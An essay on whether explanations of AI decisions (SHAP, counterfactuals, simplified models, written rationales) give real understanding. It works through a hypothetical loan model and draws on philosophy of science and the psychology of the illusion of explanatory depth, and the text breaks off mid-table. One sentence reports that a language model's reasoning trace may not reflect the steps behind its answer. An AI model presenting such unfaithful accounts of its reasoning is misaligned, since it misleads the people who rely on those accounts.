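# Do explanations of AI decisions produce understanding or only a sense of it?

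## What do explanations of AI decisions consist of?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models comprehensible to people. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past data. A bank, for example, supplies the records of thousands of old loans, and the computer produces a formula that estimates the risk of lending to a new applicant. Nobody writes the formula's rules by hand, and in a large model they may involve millions of interdependent values. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) accept that people may never fully grasp such a model's decision criteria. Users instead get something more limited called an explanation, which may be a coloured picture, a list of numbers or a paragraph of prose.

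### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses a model that considers only two facts about an applicant (real models use many more): whether the credit record contains a bad item, such as a missed payment, and whether the applicant is self-employed or salaried. The model assigns a risk of 0.1 to anyone without a bad item, 0.3 to a salaried applicant with one, and 0.8 to a self-employed applicant with one. The bank refuses applicants with a risk of 0.5 or above, so it turns down a self-employed woman with a bad item on her record.

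The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score or override it, so he wants to know what the score is based on and whether that makes sense for this applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that someone in the applicant's position would ask whether the treatment is fair and what she could do differently next time. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, adds in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that she needs enough information to spot an error or discrimination and to challenge it. The developer mainly wants to know whether the model works as intended.

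An explanation that satisfies one audience can be of no use to another. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers handing a model over to the people who will use it to make decisions. The engineers provide a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The decision-makers then ask why one variable outranks another, or how the prediction would change if somebody intervened, and they cannot answer either question from the list.

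European law entitles the applicant to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment. Under data protection law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this, but giving her the algorithm is not enough. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, but only where other EU law does not already grant one. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. The Act has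 applied in general since 2 August 2026, but under an amending law the rules that classify such systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended text, in Holistic AI's copy of *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether an applicant can invoke it before then.

### The kinds of explanation

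A local explanation explains why the model gave one output, such as the 0.8 for this applicant, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The applicant mostly wants a local explanation, and the developer mostly wants a global one. It is a mistake to treat a local explanation as a global one. A local explanation covers only the segment of the model that bears on one decision, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, and is not evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust.

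Much of the research concerns feature attribution, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which the business magazine Raconteur, in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes as becoming standard components of company systems. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, with the copies most like the real applicant counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory, developed by the economist Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

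For images, attribution is usually shown as a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture by their influence on the output. If a model finds pneumonia in a chest X-ray, for example, the map might highlight one corner of the lung. For text, attribution highlights the influential words.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The refused applicant could be told that if she had been salaried, her risk would have been 0.3 and the bank would have lent to her. This is close to what the Court of Justice had in mind. But the bank would also have lent to her if there had been no bad item on her record, since her risk would then have been 0.1. Whoever writes the explanation has to pick one, and the choice matters to her because she may be able to take a salaried job but cannot undo a missed payment.

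An explanation by example shows the cases in the training data that the model treats as most similar to the one at hand, without making any statement about features. The loan officer would see a few past borrowers and what became of their loans, and would have to work out what they have in common with the applicant.

Some models, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a table of points, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. The loan model's three scores are one example, and a real credit score is another. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, replaced a model that used about 250 data points with one that uses twelve criteria, as Mondaq reported in *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. Each criterion adds points to a total between 0 and 999, and consumers can recalculate their own score.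 Models like this are easy to confuse with simplified stand-ins, such as a small decision tree fitted to the outputs of a large model. The tree is just as readable, but the large model still makes the decisions, and the two can disagree.

Finally, written rationales give reasons in ordinary language. The bank's refusal letter is one example. The Polish news site Dziennik.pl warns in *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności* that a letter citing only "internal criteria" may fall short of Article 86 if the customer does not learn which data were decisive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write rationales on request. Many also generate a reasoning trace, a text that comes before the answer. Users often read it as the steps that led to the answer, but it may not show those steps.

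### A Shapley explanation, step by step

SHAP's numbers look simple but are easy to misread. In the loan model, suppose the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common. The average risk is then (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.325. The refused applicant's score of 0.8 is 0.475 above that average, and SHAP divides this difference between her bad item and her self-employment.

To do this, it reveals her features one at a time and records how the expected score changes, averaging over the features not yet revealed. Applicants with a bad item have an average risk of (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55, so revealing her bad item first raises the expected score by 0.225, from 0.325 to 0.55. Revealing that she is self-employed then raises it by 0.25, to 0.8.

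The order affects the result. If her self-employment comes first, the expectation goes to the average for the self-employed, (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45, a rise of only 0.125, and the bad item then accounts for the remaining 0.35. SHAP settles the matter by averaging over both orders:

- bad item: (0.225 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.2875
- self-employed: (0.25 + 0.125) / 2 = 0.1875

The two values add up to 0.475, as they must.

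A self-employed man with a clean record has a risk of 0.1, which is 0.225 below the average, and he gets his loan. If his clean record comes first, the expectation drops from 0.325 to 0.1, a change of −0.225, and adding his self-employment changes nothing. If his self-employment comes first, the expectation rises by 0.125 to 0.45, and his clean record then lowers it by 0.35. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.2875 for the clean record and +0.0625 for self-employment. The same procedure gives the values for the two kinds of salaried applicant.

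| Applicant | Risk | Credit record | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, bad item | 0.8 | +0.2875 | +0.1875 |
| Salaried, bad item | 0.3 | +0.1625 | −0.1875 |
| Self-employed, no bad item | 0.1 | −0.2875 | +0.0625 |
| Salaried, no bad item | 0.1 | −0.1625 | −0.0625 |

An applicant without a bad item has a risk of 0.1 whatever his job. But the self-employed man with the clean record is likely to read his +0.0625 as the amount that self-employment adds to his risk, and to conclude that a salaried job would lower it to about 0.04. The +0.0625 comes entirely from the order in which his employment is known and his credit record is not, so the average includes self-employed people with bad items, though he has none. A salaried applicant with a clean record has the same score, and an officer comparing the two explanations could easily suspect that self-employment had counted against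 one of them.

The same reading does more harm to the refused woman. Subtracting the 0.1875 for self-employment from her 0.8 gives 0.6125, and subtracting the 0.2875 for the bad item instead gives 0.5125. Both results are still refusals, so an officer who reasoned this way would tell her that neither change alone could get her the loan, when in fact either would.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct here. Its values describe how the expected score changes as information about the applicant is added, but most readers want to know what would happen if something about the applicant were different. Experts can confuse the two as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues write that in some cases such weights can be interpreted directly as a sensitivity, the amount by which the output varies when a feature changes, and they cite the paper that introduced SHAP as one example. In the loan model, that interpretation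 is wrong for every applicant in the table.

They also explain why any method that gives each feature a single number will fall short, using an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If he then learns that it has three wings, he will suppose that it lost one, but if it has two, he may decide that it is a fly, so the effect of a change depends on its size. He will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, so the effect of one feature depends on another. Self-employment in the loan model also depends on another feature. It adds 0.5 to the risk of someone with a bad item and nothing to the risk of anyone else, and no single number can convey both facts. For a global explanation, developers often rank the features by averaging the sizes of their SHAP values over many applicants,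 which here gives 0.225 for the credit record and 0.125 for employment. The ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show that employment matters only for people with a bad item.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output; some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to its reader, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

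Suppose somebody approximates the loan model with a formula that adds up one weight per feature. The best fit over the four kinds of applicant starts at −0.025 and adds 0.45 for a bad item and 0.25 for self-employment. This sounds like a sensible summary of lending, but it puts the refused woman at 0.675 instead of 0.8 and gives the salaried applicant with a clean record a negative risk of default, which is impossible. Conversely, if a model's scores depended on the hour at which people submitted their forms, a faithful explanation would look absurd to the loan officer but would be very useful to the developer.

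Simplified models of this kind can be useful without being exact. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them with Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it stops working. A loan applicant who receives a few weights doesn't know where the approximation stops working, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that an approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't know its limits. They also found in 2019 that researchers in the field generally avoided testing where their approximations hold.

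An explanation can be both faithful and plausible and still lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. The values for the self-employed man with a clean record add up exactly to the gap between his score and the average, and it seems natural that self-employment should count as a risk. This may give him a sense of understanding why the model scored him as it did, but if he did understand, he could also work out that a salaried job would not change his score.

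## What does it take to understand a model's decision?

The self-employed man with the clean record read a correct explanation of his score and still drew a wrong conclusion about what a salaried job would do for him. Whether he understood the score depends on what understanding is. Speith and colleagues (2024) say that the lack of clarity about this hinders progress in explainable AI. Philosophers have studied the question for much longer, mostly in relation to science, and they would disagree with one another about which of the bank's loan officers understand the decisions they pass on.

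### The decision, the model and the borrowers

Local explanations cover one decision, and global explanations cover the whole model. But a loan officer may also want to understand what the model is about, in this case borrowers and why some of them fail to repay.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions that a refused applicant might ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. People often confuse the two, and according to the paper, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with the distinction. Models often rely on proxies, features that accompany a cause without being the cause. Suppose self-employed borrowers with a missed payment default more often because their income is irregular. The loan model includes employment but not income, so "because you are self-employed" is a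 correct answer to the first question but a wrong answer to the second. An applicant who moved to a salaried job with equally irregular pay would get the loan but be no more likely to repay it.

Saliency maps can cause a similar confusion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a map that highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model has classified as a young adult. The map shows where the relevant information is, but not whether the model used the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. Viewers will probably fill that gap with what they know about young people, which may have nothing to do with the model.

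Understanding why a model made a decision is also different from judging whether the decision was right. An officer can understand why the model gave 0.8 and still think that 0.8 is absurd. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) similarly separates explanations of a system's behaviour from justifications of it.

### Knowing why and understanding why

Philosophers also distinguish understanding why something is so from understanding a subject matter, such as a system whose parts depend on one another. Neither is the same as knowing why. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. He knows why the earth is warming, but not what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa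 in 1883. To answer, he would need a basic grasp of how the atmosphere works. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding why is a local form of understanding a subject matter. On this view, understanding a model's decision requires understanding some of the model.

An applicant who is told that the bank refused her because of her bad item and her self-employment knows why she was refused. To understand why, she would also have to know how the model treats a salaried applicant with a bad item and a self-employed applicant without one. She could try to find out by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes. Páez has a low opinion of this method because it yields only generalisations from a few trials, whereas genuine what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.

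How serious this objection is depends on the size of the model. She can learn everything about the loan model from four trials. SCHUFA's old credit score used about 250 data points, which would allow more than 10<sup>75</sup> combinations even if each could take only two values. Somebody who had tried a hundred of them would be guessing about the rest, unless the model were very regular. With two values each, the twelve criteria of the new score would allow 4,096 combinations.

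### Must an explanation be true?

On the factive view, an explanation must be true to give understanding. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. However convinced the man is, he doesn't understand why his house burned down. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and without a truth requirement, it would be hard to deny that phlogiston explained combustion. For AI, the factive view implies testing whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with what the model did.

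Páez argues that explanations of opaque models can't pass this test. The training of a deep neural network involves randomness, and nobody can trace a particular success or failure to a particular path through its layers. We can give a true description of the network's general design, but that doesn't explain any one decision. According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), the philosopher Juan Durán similarly concludes that no current approach provides scientific explanations.

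Páez's argument seems too strong. After training, the values in most networks stay fixed, and a computer can list every step from the input to the output. That list is true and complete, but no person could follow it. It is hard to find an explanation that is true, complete and short, but easier if the explanation can be incomplete. For example, "If you had been salaried, the bank would have lent to you" is short and true, and the bank can check it by running the model once. Páez would call it a hypothetical statement and not an explanation, but it still tells the applicant something true about the model.

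Other short and true statements come from logic. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) contrasts popular methods, which often lack rigorous guarantees, with formal methods that derive explanations by logical reasoning. One kind of formal explanation, an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of facts about the input that is sufficient for the output whatever the other facts are. For the refused woman, the set contains both her bad item and her self-employment, since neither is enough for a refusal without the other. For the self-employed man with the clean record, it contains only the clean record. His employment doesn't appear because it makes no difference to the loan decision, and there is no number for him to misread. But proving that a set of facts is sufficient is much harder for a large network than for a model with four possible inputs,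 and the smallest such set may be too long to read.

### When a false explanation helps

Many good scientific explanations are not strictly true. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge uses Newtonian physics, which is false, but Páez finds it hard to believe that this prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse. A subway map distorts the distances between stations to make the network easier to understand, but it has to show the right lines and intersections. Páez adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough". Such a model may be approximately true, or wrong only in ways or cases that don't matter for its purpose.

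It isn't always obvious which errors matter. *SIDEs* (2024) compares two simplifications. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other, but it is still useful. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and the simplification had to be removed. Both models contain falsehoods, but the one in the Dutch model affected what people wanted to learn from it.

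The additive formula for the loan model, with its one weight per feature, is a simplification of the same sort:

| Applicant | Risk in the model | Risk in the formula | Decision in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, bad item | 0.8 | 0.675 | refuse |
| Salaried, bad item | 0.3 | 0.425 | lend |
| Self-employed, no bad item | 0.1 | 0.225 | lend |
| Salaried, no bad item | 0.1 | −0.025 | lend |

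The formula misses every score by 0.125 but gets all four decisions right. For the refused woman, it gives a risk of 0.425 without the 0.25 for self-employment and 0.225 without the 0.45 for the bad item, which correctly implies that either change would get her the loan. The officer who subtracted her SHAP values told her the opposite, although the values were exact. The formula is therefore more useful than the SHAP values to somebody who wants to know what would change the decision, even though its scores are wrong.

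The formula is harmful for other purposes. If the bank used the scores to set interest rates, an officer with the formula would tell the self-employed man with the clean record that a salaried job would reduce his risk by 0.25, when it would not reduce it at all. If the bank lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, the officer would expect the bank to refuse the salaried applicant with a bad item, who would in fact still get a loan. Páez therefore requires a simplified stand-in to fit the original model well, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended user. Mittelstadt and colleagues share the concern about limits, but they object that such approximations resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations, a resemblance Páez considers an advantage.

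Some critics call such explanations mere rationalisations, because the simplified model computes something different from the original and gives users a false impression of understanding it. Defenders reply that the ideal gas law also misrepresents what molecules do, and that a good simplification leaves out factors that make no difference and highlights the pattern people are interested in. This reply works only where users know the limits of the simplification, as physicists do with the gas law. The additive formula also hides how the effect of employment depends on the credit record.

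### What a person can do

A true explanation is not enough for understanding either. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) describes a physics novice who memorises a law of refraction, some starting conditions and a consequence. Everything he can recite is true, but he doesn't understand why the consequence follows.

Many philosophers conclude that understanding consists at least partly in abilities. Alison Hills describes it as a kind of control over the relation between a fact and the reason for it. A person who understands can follow an explanation, give one, and explain similar cases. Others emphasise the ability to answer what-if questions. Speith and colleagues apply the abilities approach to AI. Other people can check whether somebody has these abilities, which is a practical advantage. The self-employed man with the clean record, for example, has not understood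 the decision, because he would say that a salaried job would lower his risk to about 0.04, when it would stay at 0.1.

Newman rejects this approach as too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A reader may follow an explanation of how a plane stays in the air: the wings turn the flow of air downwards, the air pushes back, and the net force on the plane is the sum of the pressure over its whole surface. Newman thinks she understands why planes fly even if she can't calculate the lift of any actual aircraft. A student, meanwhile, can get correct predictions by putting numbers into a formula without knowing why the formula works. Being able to predict is therefore a sign of understanding but not what understanding consists in.

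In his own account, understanding consists in the inferences people make as they take in an explanation. They have to connect its steps and work out which properties of the cause make it produce the effect. He draws on reading research, in which the psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguishes comprehension, which is largely automatic, from deliberate problem solving. In a 2001 experiment by Cain and colleagues, children with poor comprehension had difficulty making inferences that combined a text with background knowledge, and worse memory for the facts did not explain the difficulty.

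The plane example is a good argument against requiring people to do calculations, but a less convincing one against requiring them to answer what-if questions. A reader who could not say whether smaller wings would give less lift would hardly seem to have understood the explanation. The student with the formula is a bigger problem for the abilities approach, because an officer could likewise get every question about the loan model right by looking up the answers.

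What it takes to understand a decision also depends on which abilities a person needs. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes two ways of understanding a light switch. Somebody who knows only that flipping the switch turns on the bulb can operate the light, while somebody who knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit can apply this knowledge to many other circuits. An officer who only has to tell applicants what would change the decision needs only the first kind of understanding, but one who has to notice when the model has gone wrong needs more.

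### Four loan officers

Suppose four officers each explain why the bank refused the woman. The first has her SHAP values and subtracts them. The second has the additive formula and knows it is reliable only for decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. The third has a card with all four scores and has never looked for a pattern in them. The fourth has followed a colleague's account of how the bad item and self-employment combine to raise the risk, but he cannot work out any other case himself.

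| Officer | Is what he believes about the refusal true? | If false, is it harmless for the decision? | Can he answer what-if questions? | Has he made the right inferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts SHAP values | No | No | No | No |
| Uses the formula | No | Yes | About decisions, but not about risks | No |
| Looks up the card | Yes, but he has no reason to give | Not applicable | Yes | No |
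| Followed the account | Yes | Not applicable | No | Yes |

The officer with the formula understands the refusal if harmless falsehoods are allowed, but not on the factive view. The officer with the card would do best on a prediction test, although Hills would also want him to be able to explain his answers. Newman would say that only the officer who followed the account understands. The verdicts differ because a strict factivist asks whether the officer's beliefs are true, Elgin whether they are good enough for their purpose, Hills what he can do, and Newman how he came to hold them.

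An officer who knows that self-employment adds 0.5 to the risk of applicants with a bad item, and nothing to anyone else's, satisfies all of them. For a real model there may be no short and exact rule, and no card could hold every combination of 250 data points. People then have to choose which kind of understanding to give up. An officer who has to judge unfamiliar cases most needs to keep the ability to answer what-if questions.

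### Understanding borrowers through the model

An officer who understands the loan model completely still doesn't know why self-employed borrowers with a missed payment default, or whether they default as often as the model predicts. Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. She argues that this, more than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model.

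Sullivan's first example is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two types of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. When no more coins needed to move, the board was segregated. Anyone can understand how this works, and it shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. But it doesn't show that they did so in any real city. Some limited evidence for that came only many years later, and she argues that until then the model explained how segregation was possible but not why it occurred.

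She then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the model can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspect this is because doctors screen for diabetes in routine check-ups, so you can't tell much about a patient from the fact that they were tested. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions. Its predictions suggest hypotheses about disease that still need to be tested.

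The third network estimates sexual orientation from photos on dating websites. Given five photos of each person, it correctly identified which of two people identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also reported that the model used grooming and profile picture conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that the model cannot explain the origins of sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

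Opacity still matters, though the comparison shows that it is not the only obstacle. To judge whether the face model supported the theory about hormones, people had to know that it relied on grooming. Sullivan accepts that some such high-level knowledge is necessary, and says that saliency maps can provide it. The less anyone knows about what a model relies on, the harder it is to decide which link to test. Critics have objected that her argument works only for a weak notion of understanding. Someone who wants to explain a disease, rather than just know that it is predictable, needs to know what patterns the model has found.

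In a second paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that greater risks from error call for both more outside validation and more transparency. She develops the comparison with Schelling's board further in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, where she treats machine-learning models in science as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without describing what produces it. If Jensen is right, evidence that the regularity is real would still not reveal its cause.

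None of this makes an opaque credit score more acceptable to the woman who was refused. She wants to know why the model gave her 0.8. Sullivan agrees that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works.

### Is reliability enough?

Some people doubt that understanding is worth insisting on. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also often turned out to be wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates the practical need to verify an AI system's recommendations from the scientific goal of understanding its internal mechanisms. On that view, a doctor could verify a diagnosis without understanding the network that produced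 it.

Páez accepts that reliability is enough when little is at stake, as with film recommendations. For more serious decisions, he objects that accuracy on past data may not carry over to new data, a problem known as dataset shift. If the bank trained its model when most self-employed applicants were established tradespeople, and many are now delivery riders, the old accuracy figure may no longer hold. He also argues that when a decision causes unexpected harm, the model's past accuracy alone is not enough to determine who is responsible.

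Even without any such change, an officer can't tell from an average when to overrule the model. Suppose the bank tests it on 1,000 old loans and it gets 960 right, or 96%. Sixty of the borrowers had only recently become self-employed. The model gets 30 of their loans right and 930 of the other 940. An officer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to overrule the model in any particular case, even though it does no better than chance for the newly self-employed.

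But he could discover this without an explanation if the bank reported accuracy for each group separately. The skin cancer model that Sullivan discusses learned mainly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. A doctor who knows this can disregard the model's advice for some patients without knowing how it works. Defenders of reliability can therefore answer much of the objection with more detailed testing.

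But the bank cannot test every group in advance. The woman might show the officer a letter proving that the missed payment on her record was a clerical error. The bank probably has no accuracy figure for applicants with a letter like that. An officer who understands the decision knows that without the missed payment her risk would be 0.1, so he can overrule the refusal and give her the loan.

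## Why can an explanation feel like understanding when it is not?

Before the officer overrules a refusal, he has to judge whether he understands it. People usually judge their understanding by how it feels.

### What the feeling is worth

Scientists and laypeople take the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped why something is so, as a sign that an explanation is good. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Many intellectual achievements come without it, and the history of science is full of what he calls counterfeit understanding. In *The psychology of scientific explanation* (2007), he adds that philosophers agree explanations should produce understanding, but few have asked how people can tell when they have it.

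Trout attributes the feeling of understanding partly to two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. His evidence on overconfidence includes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp. Psychologists and psychology students read a man's case history in four instalments and answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each one. As they read more, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

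Hindsight makes an outcome seem to have been likely all along. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how probable various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were. Afterwards the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. People who read explanations of AI decisions are prone to this bias because the explanation usually arrives with the decision. An officer who already knows that the bank refused the woman will find it natural that a bad item and self-employment led to a refusal. He might find it just as natural that the bank lent to a salaried applicant with a bad item, although he could not have said beforehand which applicants the model would refuse.

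According to Trout, only the truth or accuracy of an explanation makes the feeling of understanding a valid cue to actual understanding. Readers who can't independently check the explanation can't apply this test. Even a true explanation doesn't guarantee understanding, as the self-employed man's misreading of his SHAP values showed.

The philosopher Henk de Regt, who regards understanding as an ability, replied in 2004 that such arguments count against the feeling of understanding but not against understanding itself. A person may have either the ability or the feeling without the other. Ylikoski (2009) agrees in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* and adds that the ability comes in degrees, whereas the feeling tends to arrive all at once. Someone who understands a computer's software but not its hardware can easily feel that they understand the whole computer.

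The feeling of understanding is still useful. Ylikoski cites the philosopher Stephen Grimm for the view that it is a fallible indicator of understanding. He also cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who suggests that it gives people the confidence to act and helps them decide when to stop looking for more information. Full understanding of most things would take more time than anyone has, so even an imperfect stopping signal is valuable. The feeling can also be a reward. Ylikoski cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, among others, on the satisfaction of curiosity, which motivates people to learn and do research.

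Other people can also exploit the sense of understanding when we treat it as a signal to stop inquiring. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that somebody who wants others to accept a system of thought can give it an exaggerated feeling of clarity, so that they stop before they find its flaws. Genuine understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and come up with new explanations. A manipulator can imitate this ease, and has an advantage over honest competitors because he doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which offer an explanation for nearly everything, and standardised bureaucratic scores, which replace complicated values with numbers that are easy to compare and communicate.

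His argument holds even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose the bank tests two explanation formats and keeps the one customers rate as clearer. If they rate the additive formula as clearer because it is tidy, the bank has chosen it for feeling clear, without checking whether customers draw correct conclusions from it.

### Zippers and helicopters

The best-known evidence that the feeling misleads people comes from experiments on everyday devices. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published them in 2002 and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth: people overrate how well they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Ylikoski and a later experiment by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, together give the steps:

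1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and give another rating.
5. They read a short expert explanation and rate once more how much they had known at the start.
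6. They rate how well they understand the item now.

Across several studies, participants' ratings of what they had known fell sharply, and many were shocked by their own ignorance. The last rating most resembles the situation of someone who has just read an explanation of an AI decision. But the procedure ends there, so it doesn't test whether participants who have read the expert's text understand as much as they think.

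When Rozenblit and Keil tested other kinds of knowledge the same way, the illusion was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and it was absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and found that the older children overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to properties of explanatory understanding that other forms of knowledge lack.

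Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil proposed for this false sense of understanding. First, people confuse what they already know with what they can work out while looking at the object. Second, they confuse understanding at one level with understanding at another. Someone who learns what a car's brakes do feels a rush of insight and assumes he also understands the brake lines and pads. Third, explanations have no obvious end point, so it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of how a helicopter works is complete than to notice whether the name of Peru's capital comes to mind. Fourth, people seldom give explanations, so they have little experience of failing to explain something.

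All four could affect the loan officer. While the SHAP values are on his screen, he can read that the bad item counted for more than self-employment, and he may not notice that he is reading rather than remembering. He may assume he knows how the two features combine because he knows that they mattered. A list of features has no natural end. He may also never have to explain a score to anyone who would catch a mistake. Researchers have since run a version of the rating procedure with SHAP explanations.

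Other psychologists have proposed further causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people substitute an easier question for a harder one. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants operating instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If asked to rate their understanding of the speaker, they may rate how well they can use it. People also overrate their understanding more when knowledge is socially desirable, and when they think about an object abstractly, which hides the gaps. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested whether power makes the illusion worse, since power is supposed to encourage abstract thinking. In three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants, they again found the illusion for devices, but power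 had only a small effect on it.

### What the fall in ratings measures

In these experiments, people rate their own understanding both times. A fall from 4 to 3 shows that they changed their minds, but not that 3 is the correct rating, or even that they interpreted the question the same way both times.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people were rating different kinds of understanding before and after they wrote an explanation. The original instructions asked how well participants felt they understood each item, which could mean knowing what a zipper is for. After writing an explanation, they would think about how it works. The researchers gave 83 students either the original instructions or new ones that asked specifically about the physical workings. The new wording made the illusion considerably smaller, by 0.60 standard deviations. It disappeared for a manual air pump and shrank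 for a zipper.

In the same experiment, some of the students first listed similar objects and compared them with the zipper or the pump, which was meant to help them write better explanations. Surprisingly, this widened the gap between their earlier and later ratings, mainly for the zipper. The result is relevant to AI explanations because comparison often helps people learn, so a designer might well add similar cases to an explanation of a model's decision.

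Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, raised a bigger problem for the usual interpretation, which is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in what they know about zippers. If that is right, explaining a zipper should not change how well they think they understand a helicopter. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third experiment used two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions, so a participant might explain a zipper and then re-rate their understanding of how snow forms.

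| Experiment | What participants re-rated | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The other devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All devices, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The item they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
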